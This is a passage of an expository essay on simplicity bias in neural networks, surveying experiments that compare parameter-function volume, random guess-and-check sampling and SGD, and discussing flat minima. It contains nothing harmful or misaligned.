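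A random matrix shows why the rule needs a short description. Dingle and colleagues filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied it by random 32-bit inputs, and set each resulting number to 0 if it was negative and 1 otherwise. A few outputs were again far more common than the rest, but their probability had no relation to their complexity. The matrix has 1,024 random entries so, like the altered four-bit model, it can favour any pattern. When they instead built the whole matrix by shifting one very regular row, the simplicity bias appeared. A network architecture also has a short description, so the bound should apply to its parameter-function map. The argument implies that any bias in the map must be towards simple functions, but not that the map is biased.

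### Why simple outputs can be rare

Solomonoff's prior also puts a lower bound on the probability of an output x, because a universal machine can run every program, including any short program for x. A more limited rule might have no input that corresponds to that short program, so a simple output can have low probability. Dingle and colleagues found many such outputs.

*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* explains why these rare simple outputs have little probability in total. Suppose the inputs are strings of n bits, and an output x has probability 2^(−K(x)−20), which is 20 bits below the bound. Then 2^(n−K(x)−20) inputs produce x. We can specify any one of them by describing x in K(x) bits and giving the input's position on the list of inputs that produce x, which takes another n − K(x) − 20 bits. Each of these inputs therefore has a description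 of about n − 20 bits. Only about one n-bit string in a million has a description that short, so outputs at least 20 bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about one in a million, up to a constant factor. The output of a randomly drawn input is therefore usually close to the bound, even though many of the possible outputs are not.

This matters for learning, because the function someone wants to learn may be one of the rare simple ones.

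### The first test on networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues applied the method to networks with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, sampling up to ten billion parameter settings. The frequencies of the resulting functions covered as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed, and all the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv scores. Changing the distribution of the parameters made little difference. The frequencies also correlated with other measures of complexity, including the size of a function's smallest logical expression and its sensitivity to input changes. These measures gave conflicting results for some functions, and Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which best captures regularity in the real world.

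The function ranked r-th by frequency had a probability of about 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or 0.011/r. This is Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies in text. If the law held for every function, the volumes would span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can test only about the first ten.

Part of this bias might have little to do with patterns. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that very wide ReLU networks favour functions that give nearly all inputs the same label, and that this preference grows with the number of layers. Such functions have short descriptions even if the exceptions follow no pattern. For example, there are 341,376 tables with exactly three ones among their 128 outputs, so about 18 bits are enough to specify one. A high frequency of these tables shows a bias towards short descriptions, but not necessarily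 one that would help with learning a regular function whose outputs are half zeros and half ones.

In random draws, no labelling of a large image set comes up twice, so Valle Pérez and colleagues could not estimate the volumes by counting. They calculated them with a formula for infinitely wide networks. On sets of ten handwritten digits, which are small enough for direct counting, the formula agreed closely with counts from ten million draws of a finite network. They also sampled 250 labellings of 1,000 photographs from a convolutional network, the standard type for images. The more probable labellings had fewer decision boundaries close to the photographs. For both photographs and digits, the total volume of the functions that fit a training set fell by many orders of magnitude as the researchers replaced more of the true labels with random ones.

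### Weakening the bias

Testing whether the simplicity bias causes networks to generalise requires changing the bias and seeing whether test error changes too, because a correlation between simplicity and volume does not establish the cause. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study with seven binary inputs, does this with tanh units, whose output is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. A tanh unit is almost linear when its weights are small and acts like a sharp switch when they are large. In a network with large weights and many layers, even a tiny difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer until their outputs are unrelated. Physicists call this the chaotic regime, and they call the opposite case, where similar inputs become more alike, the ordered regime.

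The networks had ten layers of 40 units, and the researchers varied σ, the spread of the initial weights, from 1 to 8. For each value they drew 100 million settings. At σ = 1, the frequencies fell steeply as the Lempel-Ziv score rose, much as they do for ReLU networks. The fall became less steep as σ increased. For ReLU networks, changing σ had almost no effect.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, networks that started with σ = 8 made many more errors than those with σ = 1. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, until both did poorly. At σ = 1, the function that training found most often was usually simpler than the target, while at σ = 8 the functions were typically more complex than the target.

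### The number of complex functions

Mingard and colleagues estimate that at σ = 8 the simplest functions still have about 10²⁵ times the average volume. Complex functions together take up more volume, though, because there are so many more of them. There are roughly 2^K functions with complexity K, so if each has a volume proportional to 2^(−aK), their total volume is proportional to 2^((1−a)K), which grows with K when a < 1.

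| Strength of the bias, a | Volume of one function with K = 20, relative to one with K = 100 | Volume of all functions with K = 100, relative to all with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10²⁴ |
| 0.5 | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| 0.9 | 5 × 10²¹ | 256 |
| 1 | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| 1.1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1/256 |

At a = 1, the bias exactly cancels the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases, so a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat distribution of complexity at σ = 1. At σ = 8, almost all the volume belonged to complex functions.

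A rough calculation shows what this does to learning. Suppose there are 2^K functions at each complexity from 0 to 128 bits, and the learner has seen 64 labels. A function unrelated to the target matches all of them with probability 2⁻⁶⁴, so the functions that fit by luck have a total volume of about 2⁻⁶⁴. The target has more volume than this only if it is simple enough. With a = 1, its complexity can be up to about 57 bits. With a = 0.75, the limit is about 39 bits. With a = 0.5, even the simplest target has a volume of only about 2⁻⁶⁶, so the functions that fit by luck outweigh every target. (Functions that differ from the target on only a few inputs also help, so a learner can have a low test error without finding the target itself.)

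Mingard and colleagues tested this account by discarding every solution whose complexity was above a chosen cap. Raising the cap above the target's complexity steadily increased the error of a learner that chose at random among the functions that fit the training data. It hardly affected the error of the networks with σ = 1, which rarely found complex solutions anyway.

They also predicted the complexity of the functions that training would find. For each complexity, they took the five functions closest to the target, calculated their average chance of matching a random training set, and multiplied it by the measured share of random networks with that complexity. The predictions were close to the results of 1,000 training runs for each of three targets, at both values of σ. Large initial weights can also make training harder, but the predictions use no information about training, so their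 success suggests that large weights harm learning mainly by changing the prior.

The pattern was similar for images. In tanh networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs, increasing σ or adding layers raised test error and gave random networks more decision boundaries. These systems are too large for the full calculation, so this similarity is the only evidence for them. Mingard and colleagues compare the slope at σ = 1 to the coding theorem for Solomonoff's prior, a comparison that Sterkenburg questions.

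### The length of a logical formula

The Lempel-Ziv score depends on the order in which we list the inputs and has no direct connection to the network's weights. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) use a network whose weights encode a logical formula. The formula is in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which joins conditions with OR, and each condition joins inputs or their negations with AND. For example, "exactly one of x and y is 1" is (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y). The formula's length is the total number of times inputs appear in it, which is 4 here.

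Each hidden unit stands for one condition, and each of its incoming weights is 1, −1 or 0. A weight of 1 means the input must be 1, a weight of −1 means the input must be 0, and a weight of 0 means the input doesn't matter. A function's complexity is the length of its shortest formula, which is also the smallest number of nonzero incoming weights that can produce the function.

Mingard's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, describes 100 million random draws from such a network with four inputs. All but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions appeared. Constant functions were the most common, and functions with long formulas were generally rare. But functions with formulas of equal length could have very different volumes. Functions that output 1 for only a few inputs were relatively common, while parity functions were much rarer.

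The case of seven inputs and 128 hidden units shows why. A given input pattern satisfies a random condition with probability (2/3)⁷, or 5.9 per cent, so on average it satisfies 7.5 of the 128 conditions. The chance that it satisfies none is about 0.04 per cent. At least 94 per cent of random networks therefore give the same output for every input pattern. The conditions overlap so much that this happens without any particular weights having to be zero.

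Overlap doesn't help with parity, because a condition that leaves out any of the seven inputs is true for some input strings with an odd number of ones and some with an even number, and one wrong condition makes the whole formula wrong. Each hidden unit must therefore either use all seven inputs in one of 64 acceptable ways or have only zero weights. That allows 65 of the 2,187 possible sets of weights for a unit. The volume of parity is at most (65/2187)¹²⁸, or about 2⁻⁶⁴⁹, whereas the average volume of all the 128-bit tables is 2⁻¹²⁸. Parity has a very short program, so volume in this network does not follow K, even roughly. Formula length is a better guide, since the shortest formula for parity has length 448, but it doesn't determine the volume either.

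Mingard also sampled from the posterior with a Monte Carlo method, which makes random changes to the weights and mostly keeps those that do not worsen the fit. With seven inputs, the sampler learned the parity of up to four of them but never beat chance on the parity of six or seven. With the parity of all seven, more examples made the predictions worse. Changing any one input reverses the parity, so a learner that extends each label to similar inputs will usually be wrong. Adding weight decay, which penalises nonzero weights and therefore long formulas, led the sampler to the exact shortest formula for the parity of four inputs but did not help with six or seven.

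### How the activation function changes the bias

A unit's activation function turns its total input into its output. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compare activation functions in *Neural Redshift*, using untrained networks with two numerical inputs and one numerical output. They calculate each network's output at every point of a grid to produce a grey-scale image. They then measure the image's complexity by how quickly the shades vary across it, by the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and by Lempel-Ziv compression. The three measures agree closely.

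Almost every random ReLU network gave a smooth, simple image, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. Doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its output, so larger weights mostly rescale the image. For tanh, sine and bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size, in line with Mingard and colleagues' results. Width made no difference. Two common components of large networks also favour simple functions. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, removed the effect of weight size, and residual connections kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying signals together, as transformers do, increased complexity.

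Teney and colleagues also built a network whose parameters are the strengths of waves of every frequency, so that it favours no frequency over another. With random parameters, it produced images like television static. Gradient descent could train the network, but it was useless for prediction. So some trainable networks with many parameters have no simplicity bias, and common architectures may have one partly because researchers kept the designs that worked. Musat's proof that random looped transformers do not resemble random programs is another reason not to generalise from one architecture to another.

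The bias of the untrained network also predicted what trained networks could learn. One task was to add several whole numbers, divide the sum by 10, 7 or 4, and decide whether the remainder was in the lower half of its possible values. A smaller divisor makes the label change more often as the inputs increase. ReLU networks could fit the training data with all three divisors, but gave correct answers for new inputs only with the divisor 10. Some networks with other activation functions learned the task with all three divisors after the researchers tuned a multiplier on each unit's input, and smaller divisors needed a larger multiplier. Networks with certain other activation functions failed at every multiplier setting, so matching the network's bias to the overall complexity of the target is not enough.

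In another task, a network could predict a number either from a handwritten digit or from a band of colour beside it. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour. Networks used the digit most when the bias was intermediate, and less when it was weaker.

Counting how often each function appears is not feasible for language models, because no two random draws would ever give the same function. Teney and colleagues instead generated 100 tokens from each of 1,000 untrained copies of GPT-2 with different random weights. The sequences were much more repetitive than random ones, and changing the activation function shifted their complexity roughly as it did in small networks. This experiment measures the typical complexity of a random model's output. It does not measure how parameter volume varies from one function to another, or show what function a model computes after training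 on text. They note that gradient descent can reach complex functions that random draws almost never produce, and that nobody knows whether these are isolated points in parameter space or connected regions.

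## Experiments that compare gradient descent with random sampling

Random draws show which functions have the most volume in an untrained network. Volume explains the results of training only if SGD ends at each function about as often as guess-and-check does. Theory gives a reason to expect this of an idealised form of SGD. Researchers have tested ordinary SGD by comparing trained networks with random ones that fit the same data, and their results conflict.

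### Noise that makes training a sampler

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with added random noise. At each step of size η, the parameters θ change by

−η ∇C(θ) + √(2ηT) · z,

where C is the total loss, ∇C is its gradient, z is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every direction, and T is called the temperature. If the steps are small and the process runs long enough, the probability of finding the parameters near θ is proportional to e^(−C(θ)/T). Let C be minus the logarithm of the prior times the likelihood. At T = 1, this probability is then the posterior. Among settings that fit the data equally well, a long run spends time in each region in proportion to its prior mass, so it ends at each function about as often as guess-and-check would.

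SGD has noise too, because the gradient on a small random batch differs from the gradient on all the data. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would be a form of Langevin dynamics if this noise had the same strength in every direction and at every parameter setting. In fact, its strength varies with both. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and every training output is exactly six times the input. Every example has zero loss and zero gradient on the curve ab = 6, so SGD stops at the first point it reaches on the curve, whereas Langevin dynamics would keep moving randomly along it.

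If the data contain some noise, SGD with a constant learning rate moves towards an optimum and then keeps bouncing around it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows how to tune this bouncing so that it approximates the posterior. The analysis covers only the spread around one optimum, whereas the parameter-volume explanation depends on how often SGD ends near one optimum instead of another.

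### Volume and basins of attraction

Gradient descent, like the repair methods in the four-bit model, can arrive at functions in different proportions from guess-and-check. For example, a model might have one parameter between 0 and 1, where settings from 0.1 to 0.2 give function A, settings from 0.5 to 0.9 give function B, and both functions fit the data. All other settings have a higher loss, with a ridge somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. Guess-and-check ends at B 80 per cent of the time, because B has four times the volume of A. Gradient descent moves downhill from a random starting point, so its result depends on the position of the ridge. If the ridge is at 0.25, gradient descent ends at B from 75 per cent of the starting points. Moving the ridge to 0.45 lowers this to 55 per cent, even though the volumes of A and B stay the same.

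Langevin dynamics would eventually spend about 80 per cent of its time in B's valley wherever the ridge is, but the wait for a crossing grows roughly exponentially with the ridge's height. At a temperature of 1, a ridge 20 units of loss high makes the wait roughly e²⁰, or about 500 million, times longer. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* describes this problem in networks that fit their training data long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. It compares training to cooling a material so quickly that it gets trapped in a disordered state. Gradient-based training can trap a network in settings that fit the data but generalise badly.

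A local search therefore need not find the solutions with the most volume. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) accept this for learners in general, but argue that the volumes of functions in a neural network differ so much that the details of the search matter less. A function's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training reaches it. In the one-parameter model, a badly placed ridge changes the basins enough to reduce the odds in favour of B from 4:1 to about 1.2:1. If B had 10²⁰ times the volume of A, even a millionfold distortion would leave the odds at 10¹⁴:1 in favour of B.

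Mingard and colleagues' other argument draws on the evolution of RNA, which they acknowledge is only an analogy. Simulated evolution tends to reach each folded shape about as often as random sequences produce it, because a search is likely to find the common shapes first. The search doesn't need to run until it reaches equilibrium, so the analogy suits training that stops at the first solution.

In one simple case, gradient descent with no added noise samples the posterior exactly. Suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights are drawn independently from the prior, and the model is trained on one example with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a label of 1. Because w₂ has no effect on the output for this example, gradient descent moves w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at its random starting value. Guess-and-check, with a small tolerance, keeps the draws in which w₁ is close to 1, and w₂ is again random. The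 two methods therefore give the same distribution over functions. In a network with nonlinear units, changing one weight alters the effect of the others, so this argument no longer works.

### Counting the functions that training finds

Mingard and colleagues measured how closely the two distributions agree for ordinary networks. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They trained it a million times, each time starting from new random weights, using the same 10,000 training images and stopping as soon as the training error reached zero. After each run, they recorded the network's labels for 100 test images and treated the list of labels as a function. They then counted how often each list appeared, out of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible lists.

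Guess-and-check would take too long to fit 10,000 images, so the experiment approximated the posterior with the formula for infinitely wide networks and drew a million samples. SGD and posterior sampling had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the training runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of each total. For frequent functions, the probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function that fits the images has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior.

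The match is less surprising than a figure as large as 10³⁰ makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were almost independent, so the probability of a list of 100 labels is close to the product of the probabilities of the individual labels. Much of the agreement over hundreds of functions may therefore come from agreement over which few images are difficult, which any two accurate learners might share.

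Another of their comparisons, with the neural tangent kernel, helps to answer this doubt. The kernel describes an idealised form of gradient descent, with an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps. Its average error on the same task was 1.69 per cent, between those of SGD and the approximate posterior. Yet the functions it found accounted for only 65.8 per cent of the SGD runs, compared with 97.7 per cent for the approximate posterior. Similar accuracy is therefore not enough to produce such a high overlap.

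The correlation also appeared with convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, with a recurrent network on film reviews, and with several variants of SGD. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 digits made it stronger, and randomising labels made it much weaker. When a fifth of the training labels were randomised and the test set had 50 images, the functions found by both methods made up 99.3 per cent of the posterior but only 24.3 per cent of the training runs. The average error was 13.4 per cent for the training runs and 5.8 per cent for the posterior. The weaker correlation fits the argument about basins, since random labels also reduced the differences in posterior probability between functions.

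Volume also cannot explain differences between training methods on the same network. With one variant of SGD, the average error on the digits was 1.13 per cent for batches of 32 images and 2.67 per cent for batches of 512, although the prior was the same. Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order effects. They use volume to explain why networks with so many parameters generalise at all, and treat how tuning improves them as a separate question.

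### Guess-and-check on a few images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) instead tested finite networks directly and argued that generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the training method. They ran guess-and-check on a version of LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters. The network had to separate two classes of handwritten digits or small photographs after training on 2 to 32 examples. Larger training sets were impractical because a random function labels 32 examples correctly only about once in 4.3 billion attempts. The network could fit the training examples while mislabelling all 10,000 test examples, so good test results were not inevitable.

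Chiang and colleagues found that random networks that fit the data generalised about as well as trained networks with similar losses, and much better than linear models. They rescaled the weights of each layer to a standard size before calculating the loss, because enlarging the weights of a network that labels everything correctly lowers its loss. Most random networks that fit have a high rescaled loss, while SGD often reaches a low one. As they acknowledge, SGD does much better when the networks are not grouped by loss. So even their own results show that SGD finds low-loss solutions more often than their volume would predict, and that it generalises about as well as random sampling only when the comparison controls for loss.

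For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used two searches that need no gradients. One changes a single parameter at a time, and the other tries random changes to the best setting found so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD, which is evidence that gradients are not essential for good generalisation. But both are local searches, as SGD is, and Chiang and colleagues do not count the result as direct support for the volume hypothesis.

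Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found that the original had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large give large outputs, so a network that has just learned to label every training example correctly already has a loss near zero. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD nearly stops while the network's decision boundary is still close to some of the examples. The standard method, Kaiming initialisation, uses smaller weights in layers with more inputs, so SGD can continue past this point.

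Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 LeNets with SGD and 2,000 with guess-and-check, all of which fitted the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for guess-and-check. With proper initialisation, SGD rose to 96.3 per cent. Guess-and-check stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change the labels a ReLU network gives.

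Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already labelled all the training images correctly, yet further training improved test accuracy in almost every case. The settings that SGD tends to reach therefore occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data, at least with 16 examples. Peleg and Hein attribute the improvement to larger margins, the distances between the examples and the decision boundary. SGD keeps increasing the margins after all the training labels are correct, whereas guess-and-check accepts any network that gives the right labels.

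These results count against the volume hypothesis but still leave volume a large role. Guessing at random between two digits is right half the time. Guess-and-check, which chooses a random network that fits 16 examples, raises accuracy by about 33 percentage points, and SGD adds about 13 more. But guess-and-check makes more than four times as many errors as SGD, a large difference for a second-order effect.

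### Width, depth and the scale of the loss

Chiang and colleagues also reported that random networks generalise better as they get wider. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the rescaling of the loss. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the norm of each layer, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A layer that copies 100 signals unchanged has 100 weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its norm is 10. A layer that copies 400 signals has a norm of 20. Neither layer enlarges the differences between inputs, but the rescaling divides the wider network's output by twice as much. Networks of different widths with the same rescaled loss may therefore have quite different margins.

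Peleg and Hein divide instead by the fastest rate at which the output changes with the input, which they estimate from the training and test images. The trend then reverses, and wider random networks have lower accuracy at any given loss. Because the result can depend on the choice of scale, they base their main conclusions on average accuracy over all the networks that fit the training data.

By that measure, greater width improved SGD but made almost no difference to guess-and-check. The probability that a random network fits the training data also stayed the same. With greater depth, guess-and-check got worse, and SGD stayed the same or got worse. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the data. The pattern was similar in LeNets, fully connected networks and small residual networks. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD and the harm from depth comes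 from the architecture. They limit the conclusion about depth to very small datasets, since deep networks do well with more data.

When trained on 400 examples, even the narrowest network reached an accuracy that SGD did not reach from a few examples. The narrow network therefore had settings that generalise well, but neither SGD nor random sampling found them from so little data.

### Measuring volumes too small to hit

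A function that guesses among ten classes has a chance of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of labelling 600 images correctly. Comparing volumes this small requires a method that can find rare parameter settings and estimate how rare they are. Wang-Landau sampling, which physicists use to count the arrangements of a material at each energy, can do both. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applies it to a small network that separates points on spirals. Here entropy means the logarithm of the volume of settings with a given training and test performance. Among settings with no training errors, the test accuracy with the most volume was very high, and it increased with the network's depth.

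The method takes a random walk through parameter space and keeps an estimate of the volume for each combination of training and test accuracy:

1. Start with the same estimate for every combination.
2. Change a few parameters at random. If the old combination has an estimated volume of g and the new one has g′, accept the change with probability g/g′, or with certainty if g′ is smaller than g.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at e, or about 2.718.
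4. Once the walk has visited all the combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root, clear the record of visits and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

If one combination has 1,000 times as many settings as another, an ordinary random walk spends 1,000 times as long in it. In Wang-Landau sampling, each visit to the common combination raises its estimate, so moves into it from the rare one become less likely to succeed. The visits even out when only one such move in 1,000 succeeds, at which point the ratio of the estimates is 1,000. Reducing f makes the estimates more precise.

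Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, combine the idea with molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of particles, by treating the network's parameters as the particles' positions. They measured volumes for four machine-learning tasks and compared the test performance that had the most volume, at a low training loss, with that of networks trained by SGD and similar methods. In the version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, they report that the high-volume networks generally did better. If so, a perfect sampler would improve on SGD. The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it had faded by a width of 1,000.

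*The Grokked Illusion* (2026), a follow-up study, suggests that volume can matter even when test accuracy does not differ. The networks first learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and then had to memorise new, noisy data. Those sampled according to volume kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common variant of SGD, fell to about 75 per cent.

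### Binary networks with up to 600 examples

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, whereas Yang and colleagues used larger training sets. Pakman and colleagues proposed that this difference explains the conflict and tested networks on training sets of intermediate size. Each weight in their networks is either 1 or −1. The base model has one convolutional layer, a layer of 64 units and an output layer, with 75,958 parameters, so there are 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks. A deeper model has a second convolutional layer, and a wider one has 128 units instead of 64. The networks were trained on 30, 300 or 600 images to sort handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten classes.

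They used Wang-Landau sampling to estimate the number of networks at each test accuracy, flipping three to nine weights at a time. To save computation, they considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a range ten percentage points wide, which they chose by trial and error to contain the peak. Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping parts of the range and sometimes exchanged networks. The runs with 300 or 600 images still took 274 to 645 hours each.

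Networks with no training errors are so concentrated around the peak that random sampling would almost certainly find one close to it. The table therefore uses the accuracy at the peak for random sampling, and compares it with the accuracy of gradient descent on the full training set and of SGD on small batches.

| Test accuracy in per cent: random sampling / full-batch gradient descent / SGD | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
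|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base model | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base model | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
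| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

For the base model on MNIST, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent shrinks from 30.2 points with 30 examples to 13.5 points with 600. All twelve gaps, six for each kind of training, are smaller with 600 examples than with 30. Four of the twelve gaps grow between 300 and 600 examples, but these increases may be due to chance because they are small compared with the variation between training runs, which reached about ten points in one case.

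Random sampling remains less accurate than gradient descent, and its progress looks less impressive when measured by the ratio of their errors. With 30 MNIST examples, the base model's error is 71.5 per cent under random sampling and 41.3 per cent under full-batch gradient descent, a ratio of 1.7. With 600 examples, the errors are 25.0 and 11.5 per cent, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio also rises for the deeper and wider models on MNIST, but it falls for all three models on Fashion-MNIST. In all six rows, random sampling with 600 examples is less accurate than full-batch gradient descent with 300. The gap in percentage points would shrink even if both methods were simply approaching their best possible accuracy, so a shrinking gap is weak evidence that training is becoming more like random sampling.

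Full-batch gradient descent does better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. It has no batch noise, so the advantage over random sampling here does not depend on that noise. The training method differs slightly from the usual one because gradients cannot change a weight that can only be 1 or −1. The researchers instead adjusted a continuous number behind each weight and used its sign as the weight when calculating the output. Pakman and colleagues point out that binary networks of moderate size differ from the networks in common use.

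### Whether more data settles the conflict

The number of examples is probably not the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues used 250 training images in their MNIST test, fewer than the 300 with which Pakman and colleagues still found that random sampling did much worse than gradient descent. But Yang and colleagues' network had 362 parameters, or about 1.4 per training image, while Pakman and colleagues' base model had 127 per image even in the largest experiment. The number of parameters per example may matter more than the number of examples, which would fit the finding that the advantage of high-volume networks shrinks as networks get wider. The two studies also differ in the type of weights and the training method, so nobody can yet say which difference is responsible.

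*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends Buzaglo and colleagues' guarantee for randomly sampled networks that fit the training data to deep ReLU networks with continuous weights. If a network of width w and depth d can reproduce the labels, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error of at most about wdWD/n, up to constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 5, that is 15,000/n. The guarantee therefore gives no useful limit on the error for training sets of a few hundred images, the size used in all the exact comparisons.

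Pakman and colleagues attribute the narrower peaks at 600 examples to simplicity bias, which they think underlies the volume hypothesis. As the data rule out more functions, the remaining volume concentrates on a smaller set of functions that fit. The experiment is compatible with that account, but it measured accuracy, not complexity, so it does not show that the functions near the peak are simple. Simplicity bias in the prior also cannot explain why gradient descent beats random sampling, because random sampling already fully reflects that prior. With 600 examples, something in the way full-batch gradient descent searches makes it 5 to 14 points more accurate than random sampling. That could be an additional preference for simple functions, or a preference for large margins, as Peleg and Hein propose.

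The theorem about matrix factorisation shows that such a preference is sometimes necessary. Suppose the task is to fill in the missing entry of a two-by-two table whose first row is 1, 2 and whose second row starts with 3. The missing entry is 6 if the rows are multiples of each other, which is the simplest pattern (rank one). The entries in a product of very wide random matrices behave almost like independent random numbers, because each is a sum of very many terms. The three known entries therefore give almost no information about the fourth, and guess-and-check fills it in nearly at random. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends towards tables of low rank and can find the 6. With many layers of limited width, random sampling also favours the simple pattern, because repeated multiplication stretches one direction far more than the others and so makes a random product close to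 rank one.

The image experiments do not follow the same rule. In Peleg and Hein's networks, greater width made almost no difference to random sampling, and greater depth hurt it. In Pakman and colleagues' networks, greater width helped random sampling in five of six comparisons, and greater depth had mixed effects. Researchers therefore have to measure how much gradient descent contributes beyond parameter volume for each architecture and task.

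## Measurements of volume and compressibility in trained networks

Guess-and-check and Wang-Landau sampling work only for small networks and small datasets. For larger networks, researchers train first, then measure how far the weights can move before the outputs change, or how coarsely the weights can be stored. This is feasible even for models with billions of parameters, but it covers only the region around the solution that training found.

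### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured the flatness of a minimum by the size of the connected region around it where the loss hardly changes. They expected flat minima to generalise because their weights need fewer bits to describe. Later researchers measured flatness by the curvature of the loss at the minimum, or by the highest loss within a small distance of it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that none of these measures is determined by the function the network computes.

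If we double the weights going into a ReLU unit and halve those coming out, the network's output stays the same. A network that multiplies its input by a and then by b can be rescaled in the same way. Suppose its loss is (ab − 6)². The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 0.02, b = 300 compute the same function, but the greatest curvature of the loss is 26 at the first and about 180,000 at the second. A function that generalises well therefore has settings where the curvature is arbitrarily high.

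Unweighted volume has a different problem, which is that it can be infinite. The settings with ab between 5.9 and 6.1 form a strip along the curve ab = 6. The strip gets thinner as a grows, but every doubling of a adds the same area, about 0.14, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite around every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless all the weights in a layer are zero, so all those minima are equally flat by this measure.

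Prior mass avoids both problems. If a and b come from a Gaussian distribution, the strip's total probability is finite, and settings like a = 0.02, b = 300 contribute almost nothing to it. Rescaling moves a setting along the strip without changing the strip or its mass. But we have to count the whole region, because rescaling a trained setting can change the mass of a small neighbourhood around it.

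Any measurement of volume also depends on the prior, which is usually the distribution of the initial weights. In the one-parameter model with a ridge, settings from 0.1 to 0.2 produce function A and those from 0.5 to 0.9 produce function B, so a uniform prior gives B four times the mass of A. If we instead draw the logarithm of the parameter uniformly, with the parameter between 0.01 and 1, A gets 15 per cent of the mass and B gets 13 per cent. Dinh and colleagues point out that flatness has a similar dependence, because reparameterizing a network can make any minimum flat or sharp without affecting its predictions. The bits-back argument still holds after reparameterization if we convert the prior along with the parameters, because relative entropy stays the same.

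Some newer measures of sharpness do not change under rescaling, but they do not necessarily predict generalisation well. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested such measures, mostly on transformers, and found that they correlated more strongly with training choices such as the learning rate than with test error. In several cases, the sharper networks had lower error on data from outside the training distribution.

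### Estimating the local learning coefficient

The learning coefficient λ describes how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance gets finer, so estimating it does not require knowing the volume itself. The method of Lau and colleagues runs Langevin dynamics near a trained setting w\*, so that it visits each setting w with probability proportional to

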